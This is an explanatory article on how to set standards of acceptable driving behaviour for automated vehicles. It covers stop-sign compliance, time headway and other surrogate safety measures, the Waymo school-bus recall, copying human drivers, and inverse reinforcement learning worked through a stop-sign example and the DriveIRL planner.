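# How to set standards of acceptable driving behaviour for automated vehicles

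## What a driving standard for automated vehicles has to settle

An automated vehicle has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. People learn that task from instructors, traffic law and years of watching other drivers, and much of it is unwritten. A company that builds automated vehicles has to write the task down in some form, and a regulator has to decide which forms to accept. Standards of acceptable driving behaviour are meant to guide both. They cover how close an automated vehicle may follow, when it must yield, and when (if ever) it may depart from a traffic rule.

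Stop signs show the difficulty. US traffic law requires a complete stop before the line, even when nobody is coming, but most drivers don't make one. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022) reviewed video of 3,004 passages through junctions with stop signs, excluding any where another vehicle or a pedestrian affected the approach. In 1,140 of them, drivers made a full stop, defined as standing still for at least two seconds. In the other 1,864, about 62%, they mostly rolled through at reduced speed. The study covered drivers with type 1 diabetes, so the exact share may not hold for motorists in general, but the habit is familiar. Drivers sometimes have a practical reason for it, because a hedge or a parked van can hide the cross street until the nose of the car is past the line.

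Where the car stops matters as well as whether it stops. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, counts drivers who stop on the crosswalk or the line as partly compliant, and drivers who slow without stopping as non-compliant.

An engineer programming a car for this junction has to choose where it stops and for how long. Autoware's *Stop Line* describes one module of an open-source driving program. The module reads the position of the line from a map, places a stopping point just before it, and sets the planned speed beyond that point to zero. It releases the car once the car has stood for a required time. Somebody must set the margin before the line, in metres, and the duration of the stop, in seconds. Another setting determines how far short of the line a car can halt and still be treated as having stopped there, so that it does not creep forward. A system that learns to drive from recordings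 may have no such settings, but how it stops still depends on how the people in the recordings stopped.

### Where automated vehicles drive, and among whom

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the technology assists a human who is still driving. A level 3 system drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over. A level 4 system handles everything, including stopping safely when something goes wrong, but only in certain areas or conditions. A level 5 system would have no such limits.

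An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is permitted to drive. It can specify the roads, weather and time of day, and an approval or permit covers the vehicle only within those limits. These conditions matter to a driving standard because a following gap that suits a dry motorway may be wrong for a wet city street.

Nearly all automated driving on public roads happens in mixed traffic, where automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The best-known example is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo's driverless service operated in 14 cities. With only a few thousand cars across those cities, Waymo's vehicles meet human drivers almost all the time, and those drivers guess what the vehicles will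 do next from what a person would do.

Companies differ in how cautiously their automated vehicles drive. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared Waymo's cars with those of Lyft, a ride-hailing company that also tested automated vehicles, at junctions without traffic lights. Lyft's cars drove more conservatively, while Waymo's drove more like human drivers.

### Behaviour standards and outcome standards

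A regulator can set a behaviour standard, which is a rule or threshold for how the vehicle must drive, such as a minimum following gap. Connected Automated Driving's *Driving behaviour*, a page from a European knowledge base, lists aspects of driving that such a standard could cover: speed and acceleration, position in the lane, lane changes, following, and interaction with other road users. An outcome standard instead sets a required result, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, without specifying how the vehicle must drive.

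Outcome standards are appealing because they measure crashes, which are what people want to avoid. Waymo's cars do very well on this measure. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes per million miles causing serious injury or death. The human benchmark is 0.21, based on police-reported crashes and weighted toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. At that rate, human drivers would have had nearly 60 such crashes over the same distance, compared with about three for Waymo's cars.

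That figure leaves open how a car should merge or yield. Two cars could have the same crash rate even if one waits for a long gap and the other slips into a short one and relies on the driver behind to brake, because no crash is recorded when that driver does brake. Crash rates are also slow to show the effect of a change. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or one in roughly 4.8 million miles, so a developer who changes a merging rule will have changed other things by the time the effect shows.

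Waymo's trouble with school buses is a real case of the same gap. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The filing describes how, after the release, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way. An older feature, designed to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, then moved them on while the stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

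So a crash count would have shown nothing wrong. In a statement that appeared in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, pointed to a pedestrian injury record far better than that of human drivers, and in the same sentence spoke of "recognizing when our behavior should be better."

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's software change had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody inside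 was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. All six vehicles violated the Texas rule on school buses, but an outcome standard would flag none of them because nobody crashed.

Testers can grade driving behaviour directly, without waiting for a crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) sorts an automated vehicle's stops into bands by distance. Of 168 runs in which the vehicle stopped, 165 fell into the "ultra-conservative" band, at distances between 5.64 and 8.06 metres. In nine runs it drove on with another vehicle offset to its right, and the smallest clearance was 0.24 metres. Someone had to decide that stopping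 six metres away counts as ultra-conservative, and a behaviour standard needs many such decisions.

### Time to collision, time headway and post-encroachment time

Most of those decisions rely on surrogate safety measures, which are quantities researchers use to judge danger without waiting for crashes. Three of these measures are very common.

- **Time to collision** is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. It gives the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed.
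- **Time headway** is the same gap divided by the following vehicle's own speed. It gives the time the follower needs to reach the place where the back of the leading vehicle is now.
- **Post-encroachment time** applies where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the next one arriving there. If a cyclist clears the patch and a car enters it 1.5 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds.

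Time to collision measures a conflict already under way, while time headway measures how much room there is if one begins. If a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 30 metres behind a car doing 20, the gap closes at 5 metres per second. The time to collision is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 seconds, and the time headway is 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 seconds. If the car in front were also doing 25, the headway would still be 1.2 seconds, but the gap would not be shrinking, so there would be no time to collision. There would be none even with a gap of only 5 metres, which almost anyone would call dangerous.

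How much room a car needs depends on who is driving. If the front car brakes hard from its original speed, at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after about 28.6 metres. The car behind, braking equally hard from its own original speed, needs about 44.6 metres. The 30-metre gap leaves it 14 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.56 seconds at its starting speed, so it hits the front car if its brakes come on any later. Few people could see the brake lights and press the pedal that quickly. A computer might, so a 1.2-second headway that is reckless for a human driver could be adequate for an automated one.

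### No agreed thresholds

Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards common ethical and safe ‘behaviour’ standards for automated vehicles*, looked for the values that researchers use. They searched literature from 2010 to 2020 in three fields whose researchers seldom read one another's work, and selected 20 studies on ethics, 24 on engineering and human behaviour, and 15 on standardisation. The engineering search returned more than 1,500 results, so they narrowed it to mixed traffic, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and handovers of control from machine to human. They chose studies they considered representative rather than attempting an exhaustive survey. Their definition of an automated vehicle was broader than the one used here because it included systems that do only part of the driving.

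They found no commonly accepted thresholds. One motorway simulation counted a conflict when time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds or post-encroachment time below 5 seconds. Another group called an event "critical" only if its post-encroachment time was under 1.5 seconds. Two simulations let automated vehicles follow at a gap of 0.6 seconds, while a study of sensor failures in platoons (lines of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control) proposed a headway of 1.4 seconds. The car in the worked example follows at 1.2 seconds, which is twice the gap allowed in those two simulations but shorter than the headway proposed for platoons.

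Some of this spread is harmless. The studies had different purposes, and a researcher studying whether conflicts fall as automated vehicles become more common can often use any reasonable threshold. One study in the review varied its time-to-collision threshold from 1 to 3 seconds and found no significant difference in the results. A regulator can't choose so freely, because a legal minimum gap of 0.6 seconds permits driving that a minimum of 1.4 seconds forbids.

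The simulations' assumptions are a bigger worry. Papadimitriou and colleagues noted that most simulations gave automated vehicles a reaction time of zero, and most had human drivers treat an automated vehicle like any other car. Both assumptions make a short gap look safer than it may be on a road. One group in the review also cautioned that researchers had taken their thresholds from studies of human driving or from standard simulation tools, and might have to reconsider them for real automated vehicles.

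### Three proposals for where the standard should come from

UN rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but someone still has to define that standard in metres and seconds. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

One option is to derive the standard from data on human driving. Researchers record people in ordinary traffic and derive rules from what they do in a particular setting, for instance with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a driver's goals from their behaviour. Some of its developers suggest that a machine can also learn how human errors are distributed, which would make it less likely to repeat them. For the stop sign, researchers would start with the 3,004 passages and identify which drivers approached it safely.

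The second source is expert judgement. Specialists set the rules using their knowledge, experience and analysis of data. They might require a full stop for a set time at a set distance from the line, regardless of what most drivers do, and they could give reasons for both numbers. The review adds that experts also make mistakes.

The third proposal, from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is to look for the best coordination between human and automated driving, without treating either as the ideal. This would partly involve making human driving more like automated driving, using technology in ordinary cars that prevents common errors and violations. Intelligent speed assistance, which warns a driver about the speed limit or holds the car to it, is an existing example. A city could also change its roads, for example by cutting back the hedge at the junction or replacing the stop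 sign with a signal.

The three approaches can be combined. Papadimitriou and colleagues recommended joining the first two, using driving data to identify the human driving patterns associated with the best safety and expert knowledge to make the result scientifically sound. That still does not settle how a vehicle should behave at a stop line, because most of the recorded drivers rolled through despite the experts' rule that they stop.

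## The case for taking the standard from observed human driving

People who want to base the standard on human driving would not treat drivers who roll through stop signs simply as offenders, because other road users have learned to expect this and an automated vehicle has to drive among them.

### Driving that other people can predict

van Loon and Martens (2015), in *Automated driving and its effect on the safety ecosystem*, use the term "forward compatibility" for how well an automated vehicle fits what other drivers expect from a human one. Compatibility would be perfect if nobody could tell the automated vehicle from a human-driven one. They expect engineers to miss this ideal by optimising, for example by holding the car in the exact centre of its lane. Most people drive just well enough to get where they are going, and their small drifts may give others a clue about what they will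 do next. Automated vehicles might therefore need some "suboptimal" habits, at least until people get used to them.

"Backwards compatibility" here means an automated vehicle's ability to anticipate human drivers from things it can measure, such as acceleration and lane position. A vehicle needs that ability whatever standard it drives to, so recordings of human driving are useful even to people who don't want automated vehicles to copy it.

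Waymo has adopted a version of the predictability argument under the name Drivership. One of its principles, as a Waymo researcher put it in Autonomous Vehicle International, is that automated vehicles "shouldn't surprise other users on the road". In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) distinguish empirical expectations, about what people will do, from normative ones, about what they should do. The two can conflict at a stop sign, where the driver behind may expect the car to roll through but a pedestrian is entitled to expect it to stop. Recordings of traffic are good evidence for empirical expectations but much weaker evidence for normative ones.

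In 2015 van Loon and Martens thought it was unclear whether forward compatibility was a problem, because there was little research on how well drivers anticipate one another. There is now some evidence that people notice the difference between automated and human driving. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants complained that the automated vehicles' intentions were unclear. One called the human-driven cars normal and the automated ones "aggressive, reckless". All the participants reported changing their own driving in response to the other vehicles. This evidence covers only how people perceived the controllers in that study, so it can't show whether unfamiliar driving causes crashes.

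### Traffic rules as costs

Driving as others expect sometimes means breaking a rule. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) note that people exceed the speed limit by a few miles an hour and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. Google's early self-driving cars had difficulty at four-way stops because they waited for the other cars to stop completely, and the other cars kept rolling. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that drivers weigh traffic laws against delay and the flow of traffic rather than treating them as absolute limits.

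Control software can make the same distinction. A planner chooses the path with the lowest total cost over the next few seconds, for instance:

cost = C₁ × (squared distance from the intended path) + C₂ × (change in steering angle)

A higher C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from its path. Engineers can add a penalty for breaking a traffic law, so that the car breaks the law only when every alternative is worse. They can also make the law a constraint, which rules out every path that breaks it.

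Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. When both lane boundaries were constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, making a bigger obstacle for the traffic behind. When crossing a boundary carried a penalty instead, and the penalty for the centre line was low (as it might be in a passing zone), the car passed the obstacle on the left. Where the oncoming lane was too dangerous, it could use the shoulder. Gerdes and Thornton would keep collision avoidance as a constraint, giving priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects.

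They admit that a robot programmed to bend the law systematically is "somewhat unsettling". They answer that a driver stuck behind a car doing the speed limit in the fast lane will be just as annoyed if the car is driving itself.

This leaves open how heavily to penalise crossing a line. Human driving is an obvious source for that penalty, since drivers make the trade-off every day and inverse reinforcement learning can infer such weights from recordings. Gerdes later put more emphasis on the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he looks for the answer to hard cases in the social contract between drivers, as set out in traffic laws and the courts' interpretation of them. That may still allow exceptions, but courts would define them, and common habit would not be enough to justify one.

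### From recordings to a limit

The most direct way to turn human driving into numbers is to record ordinary traffic, sort the recordings into situations, measure gaps and accelerations in each, and choose a point in the resulting distribution as the limit. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, did the first three steps on a large scale and gave an example of choosing a limit.

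Their recordings came from a Michigan project that began in August 2012 and fitted about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses with radio units that broadcast each vehicle's speed and position. For following and lane changes, they used 98 cars that also had a forward-facing camera, which measured the distance to the vehicle ahead with an error of up to 5% at 45 metres and 10% at 90 metres.

An episode counted as car-following if it lasted more than 50 seconds at over 10 metres per second, with a vehicle no more than 90 metres ahead and nobody changing lanes or cutting in. These criteria yielded 161,009 episodes, 75,353 of them on highways and the rest on local roads. The data also included 422,249 cut-ins, in which another vehicle moved into the lane ahead of the camera car.

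Observed driving can be sorted by weather as well as by road type. Mcity, the University of Michigan's automated-vehicle test centre, describes a project that used live video of a junction in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The researchers collected more than 5,000 gaps in traffic that drivers accepted or rejected, about 2,000 of them on snowy days. The rejected gaps show what drivers considered too short, which a record of completed manoeuvres can't show.

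Huang and colleagues then measured each situation:

| Measure | Highways | Local roads |
|---|---|---|
| Average time headway | 1.42 s | 2.07 s |
| Range for the middle half of drivers | 1.21–1.60 s | 1.77–2.33 s |
| Headway at each driver's 2.5th percentile, averaged over drivers | 0.44 s | 0.80 s |
| Start of each driver's hardest 2.5% of braking, averaged over drivers | 2.81 m/s² | 2.64 m/s² |
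| Cut-in distance: closest tenth begin within | 17.0 m | 21.8 m |
| Cut-in distance: most distant tenth begin beyond | 96.2 m | 85.7 m |

The car in the earlier worked example, following at 1.2 seconds, would be among the closest-following quarter of these drivers on a highway.

The last step is to choose the limit. In Huang and colleagues' example, an automated vehicle whose lane changes are no more aggressive than 90% of human ones could cut in 17 metres ahead of another car on a highway and 22 metres ahead on a local road. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a 17-metre gap leaves the driver behind a headway of 0.57 seconds. The limit is also shorter on highways, even though traffic there is usually faster. People would ask an expert who proposed these two distances to justify them, and a percentile doesn't provide that justification.

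Speed is another area where normal driving can conflict with the law. Huang and colleagues also analysed 321,945 trips by 2,468 drivers in the Ann Arbor area. In free-flowing traffic, drivers kept close to the posted limit on local roads but went well above it on highways, especially where the limit was low. An automated vehicle that obeyed a 45 mph limit on such a highway would be much slower than the traffic around it.

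Testers have since used some of these figures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* grades how an automated vehicle follows another at a steady speed. A headway below 0.5 seconds is "aggressive", 0.9 to 2.2 is "normal" and anything above 3 is "ultra-conservative". The 0.5-second boundary is close to Huang and colleagues' 2.5th percentile, and the normal range includes their highway average of 1.42 seconds. The other boundaries come from other sources, such as German traffic law for 0.9 and driving manuals for 3. Autoware's program was rated ultra-conservative in all 120 runs, with headways between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds.

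No plausible choice of boundaries would change that verdict, though the choice could matter for a car nearer the middle. The car under test had a free-flow speed of about 30 km/h, but the 1.42 seconds came from highways. On local roads, more than a quarter of the Michigan drivers had average headways above 2.2 seconds, which counts as conservative on the scale. The comparison is rough because the test uses the shortest headway in a run, not the average, but it suggests that some ordinary driving would get a lower rating.

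### Whose driving counts

The 17-metre limit comes from leaving out the closest tenth of highway cut-ins. A regulator who wanted automated vehicles to drive like the most cautious tenth would require 96.2 metres, or 3.2 seconds at 30 metres per second. That is more than five times the first limit, though both come from the same recordings.

Different reasons for copying human drivers also favour different parts of the distribution. If the aim is to avoid surprising anyone, the car should stay near the middle, because a driver who always waits for a 96-metre gap is unusual too. If the aim is safety, the cautious end looks better. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) propose to train a model on human trajectories recorded by drones, more than 7.5 million so far, and let developers check whether an automated vehicle falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of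 human driving in a given situation. A car could then fall outside the range by being either too cautious or too aggressive. The paper reports no test of this proposal, and someone would still have to justify the choice of those percentiles.

The choice of drivers matters as well as the choice of percentile. Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, analysed more than 34 million miles of driving by over 3,400 Americans. On roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers aged 16 to 19 kept a headway under 1.5 seconds for about 48% of the miles they drove behind another vehicle, compared with about 30% for drivers aged 65 to 69. If a regulator banned the closest tenth of following, the minimum headway would be roughly 0.67 seconds based on the teenagers' driving and 0.95 seconds based on the older drivers', by interpolation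 between Beale and Ali's figures. The difference is about 8 metres at 65 mph.

Copying only crash-free drivers would not narrow the group much, because crashes are so rare. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* uses a Michigan average of three crashes per million miles. At that rate, Beale and Ali's drivers would have had about 100 crashes in total, so around 97% of them would count as crash-free, including many who follow the vehicle ahead at half a second. Many more years of records per driver would exclude more drivers. Drone recordings can't be used this way unless someone links the vehicles to their drivers.

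Companies have compared their cars with different kinds of human driving. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, compared its crash rate with that of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) describes a model, used for collision avoidance, of a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Almost anyone can fit that description one minute and not the next, so this standard is based on moments of driving rather than a group of people.

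Huang and colleagues want automated vehicles to merge into the "local driving culture", which would mean a different standard in each region. Some of the experts' answers in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) favoured adapting to local norms on yielding, while others favoured upholding the law despite unsafe local habits. More recordings would describe those habits better, but they wouldn't settle whether automated vehicles should adapt to them.

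### Copying the cars nearby

Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, avoid choosing a reference group in advance. Their car copies whoever is around it, provided those drivers agree with one another. It starts with an ordinary reward function, a formula that scores driving, in this case for things like staying on the road and avoiding collisions. They then subtract a penalty for differing from the other cars:

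penalty = β × (difference from the group's average) ÷ (variance within the group)

The car adds up this penalty over several features of motion, such as direction and distance travelled, and over three groups: cars that have passed through its current position, cars in its lane, and cars nearby on the road. When the cars in a group move alike, the variance is small and the penalty for differing from them is large. With a variance of 0.1, the penalty for the same difference is 100 times as large as with a variance of 10. β sets the overall weight of copying relative to the car's own goals.

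Landolfi and Dragan simulated an automated car that was penalised for driving differently from the cars around it. The car couldn't detect a stalled vehicle ahead, but it swerved because the cars in front had swerved. Without the penalty, it crashed. With the penalty, it also moved over for an ambulance, although it had not been programmed with the rule, and it sped up when everyone else was over the limit, though it never quite matched their speed. When the other cars drove erratically it didn't copy them, and when they had only their speed in common it copied only their speed. But when three cars ahead left the highway, it took the exit too, although its own route went straight on. And when Landolfi and Dragan added enough noise to the other cars' swerves to obscure the pattern, it hit the stalled vehicle.

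They showed videos of these scenarios to 12 people, who rated the copying car as safer and less frustrating overall despite the wrong exit. A second survey of 12 people left out the crash, in case the crash alone explained the result. Ten still preferred to ride in the copying car, and 11 preferred to share the road with it. Both samples were small, and the videos showed simplified simulations in which the car knew exactly where every other vehicle was. Still, the second survey is some evidence that people value a car that fits in, even when fitting in doesn't prevent a crash.

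Landolfi and Dragan present copying other drivers as a stopgap for situations that a car can't yet interpret. They warn that if the car compares enough features of other drivers' behaviour, it will always find something to copy. Low variance in a feature shows that drivers agree, but they may all be wrong. In Austin, five ordinary vehicles passed the stopped school bus, and a car using this method could have detected their agreement and passed the bus too.

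## How inverse reinforcement learning infers driving rules from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a penalty, such as the one for crossing a centre line, by searching for values that would make the recorded driving a sensible choice.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a computer searches for driving that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with examples of driving and searches for a reward function that would explain them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested motorway. Recordings of earlier cars on entry ramps can show how a typical driver weighs speed against safety, so nobody has to specify those preferences by hand. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an early application to driving, a 2004 experiment by Abbeel and Ng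 in which a simulated car learned different driving styles from different demonstrations.

A reward function appeals to standard-setters because it applies more widely than a percentile threshold taken directly from recordings, which limits one measure in one kind of situation. The reward function can rank any path through any situation, including situations nobody recorded, provided its terms still describe what matters there.

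### Trajectories, features and weights

The data are trajectories, which list a car's position, heading and speed at regular intervals, for instance every 0.2 seconds for 10 seconds. Researchers choose features, which are numbers that summarise what a driver might care about. *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) uses five features, based on distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, heading, speed and distance to other vehicles.

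The reward for a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of its features:

R(τ) = w₁ × φ₁(τ) + w₂ × φ₂(τ) + …

Here φ₁(τ) is the first feature, summed over the whole trajectory, and w₁ is its weight. A positive weight means the driver seeks more of that feature, and a negative weight means the driver avoids it. The researchers choose the features and estimate the weights from the recordings, as far as the recordings allow.

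Drivers aren't perfectly consistent. If the model assumed that they always took the path with the highest reward, a single odd manoeuvre could contradict every possible set of weights. The maximum-entropy version of the method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead makes better paths more likely:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) ÷ (the sum of exp(R) over all the available trajectories)

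The model makes one path about 2.7 times as likely as another if its reward is higher by 1, and about 20 times as likely if its reward is higher by 3. It is called a maximum entropy model because its probability distribution has the most entropy of all those that produce the same average features, meaning that it requires the fewest assumptions about anything else.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The logarithm of a recorded trajectory's probability is its reward minus the logarithm of the sum in the formula. If a weight changes slightly, the first part changes by the feature's value in the recording, and the second by the average value the model expects. That gives the update rule:

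new weight = old weight + α × (average feature observed − average feature expected)

The number α sets the size of each step. If the recorded drivers keep further from other vehicles than the model predicts, the weight on distance goes up. The computer then recalculates the probabilities and repeats the step until the predicted averages match the observed ones. With a reward of this form, the procedure can't get stuck at a poor fit, but more than one set of weights may fit equally well.

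### The stop sign again

Suppose that drivers at a stop sign have two options. Rolling through saves 3 seconds and adds one unit of risk, and 80% of drivers roll. Delay and risk are both costs, so the reward is

R = −w_delay × (seconds of delay) − w_risk × (units of risk)

A full stop has a reward of −3·w_delay, and rolling has a reward of −w_risk. In the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(3·w_delay − w_risk). The observed ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so

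3·w_delay − w_risk = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

This is one equation with two unknowns, so different pairs of weights can satisfy it, such as 1 on delay and 1.614 on risk, or 0.5 on delay and 0.114 on risk. A driver with the first pair would accept a unit of risk only to save at least about 1.6 seconds, while a driver with the second would accept it to save a quarter of a second. Both pairs predict that 80% of drivers roll, so no number of further recordings at this junction could show which is right.

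The update rule doesn't help. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts that half the drivers will roll, for an average delay of 1.5 seconds and an average risk of 0.5. The observed delay is lower, at 0.6 seconds, and the observed risk is higher, at 0.8. Both features are costs, so the weight on delay has to rise and the weight on risk has to fall. With α at 0.1, the first step changes the weight on delay to 0.09 and the weight on risk to −0.03, which raises the predicted share of rolling drivers from 50% to 57%. The weights eventually settle at about 0.416 and −0.139, which fit the data perfectly and describe a driver who likes risk. An engineer could forbid negative weights, but the same procedure would then set the weight on risk to zero. The final weights also depend on the starting weights.

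An automated vehicle would normally choose the path with the highest reward. Rolling scores 1.386 higher than stopping with any of these weights, so the vehicle would roll every time, although a fifth of the drivers it learned from stopped. The same would happen if it learned from the video recordings described earlier, in which 62% of drivers rolled, because rolling scores higher whenever more than half of drivers roll. A car could instead choose at random in the same proportions as people do, but a standard that has cars stop on one visit in five is hard to defend.

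The 20% could also arise because every driver stops on one visit in five, or because a fifth of drivers always stop and the rest never do. Pooled recordings give the same weights in both cases.

### How varied situations help

The driver's behaviour at a second junction can distinguish between the explanations if the trade-off there is different. Suppose a hedge hides the cross street, so rolling adds two units of risk but still saves 3 seconds.

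| Weight on delay | Weight on risk | Share rolling at the first junction | Share rolling at the junction with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.614 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 80% | 78% |
| 0.416 | −0.139 | 80% | 82% |

If 44% of drivers roll at the second junction, the two equations together give weights of 1 and 1.614. A car with those weights would stop at the hedge, while a car with either of the other pairs would roll through. The ambiguity is therefore harmless at junctions like the recorded one but causes errors in new situations, which are the reason for wanting a reward function.

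More data would help to choose between the three pairs of weights only if it came from junctions with a different ratio of time saved to risk added. A junction where rolling saved 6 seconds and added two units of risk would not help, because all three pairs would predict that 94% of drivers roll there.

Respect for the law is harder to isolate. A researcher could add a feature for breaking a traffic rule, but rolling through a stop sign always breaks one, so the feature's weight would be mixed up with the weight on risk. Recordings at yield signs, where drivers may legally roll through if the way is clear, could help separate the two. If the researcher leaves the feature out, any effect the law has on drivers will show up in the other weights.

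The calculation also assumes that drivers know the hedge doubles the risk. Drivers who don't realise how much it hides may roll because they misjudge the danger, but the model will infer that they are indifferent to it. Data from more junctions may not solve this problem. A regulator would want to treat misjudgement differently from indifference, since drivers who misjudge a risk might not take it if they understood it.

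### DriveIRL in Las Vegas

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) used a learned reward function to control a real car. They worked for Motional, which develops automated vehicles, and called their planner DriveIRL. They trained it on 182,032 clips of a skilled driver in central Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, for a total of about 556 hours. They mainly wanted to study how the car should follow other vehicles, so they left out clips with lane changes.

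DriveIRL first generates candidate trajectories, typically 50 to 150, ranging from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate acceleration at 1.5. A safety filter then removes those that could lead to a collision. Finally, a neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

The network learned its scores with the maximum-entropy formula. For each clip, training raised the probability of the candidate closest to what the human driver had done. The sum in the formula is easy to calculate because the set of candidates is limited. The network received features such as time to collision, the gap and relative speed to the vehicle ahead, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), and how closely the car kept to the speed limit. The final score is still a weighted sum, but the network first combines these features into new quantities, using about 88,700 adjustable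 parameters in total. Nobody can therefore read off how many seconds of delay are worth a unit of risk, as was possible in the stop-sign example.

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the planner on 3,000 recorded scenes, letting it drive for 10 seconds in each while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. They compared it with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, and with a car that kept to its lane at constant speed.

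| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Deviation from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 3.96 |

Learning made the car's path much more like the human driver's. But DriveIRL without its filter tailgated only slightly less than the formula, while the human driver had a tailgating rate of zero. The other vehicles in the test were recorded and couldn't react to the car, so if the planner drove more slowly than the human had, the car might be hit by a vehicle whose real driver would have braked. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore treat their safety scores as a lower bound.

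The filter is an expert's rule that the gap to the vehicle ahead must never fall below 1.5 metres, assuming that vehicle brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared and the automated vehicle follows its planned path for one second before braking at up to 2.5. For a car following another at a steady 10 metres per second (36 km/h), this requires a gap of about 21 metres, or a headway of 2.1 seconds. That is about the average headway on local roads in Huang and colleagues' Michigan data, so roughly half the drivers there would fail the test at that speed. The engineers' braking figures set the minimum gap, and the learned reward is used only to choose among the paths that meet it.

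The engineers' decisions also affected what the network learned. They normally removed possibly unsafe candidates before choosing the one closest to the human's path. In a test on 1,000 scenes, skipping this step during training raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.036 and the tailgating rate from 0.015 to 0.049. The human driver may have done nothing wrong in those clips, since the candidate closest to a safe path can itself be unsafe. The collision rate was even higher, at 0.055, when the network learned from the same recordings without a feature for time to collision, which directly measures how soon the car would hit something.

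In tests on the Las Vegas Strip, a trained operator was ready to take over from the car. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones and at bus stops, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. The car dealt with heavy traffic, cut-ins and hotel pick-up zones, so the method can work on a busy street. But fewer than 16 miles of automated driving cannot show whether DriveIRL would crash more or less often than human drivers, because crashes are too rare.

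### Cars that influence other drivers

In other driving research, the learned reward function describes another road user. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) used inverse reinforcement learning to model a human driver near the automated vehicle. Engineers gave the automated vehicle its own reward function. For each action the car might take, its planner predicted the response that would score best on the human's reward function, then chose the action that would score best on the car's.

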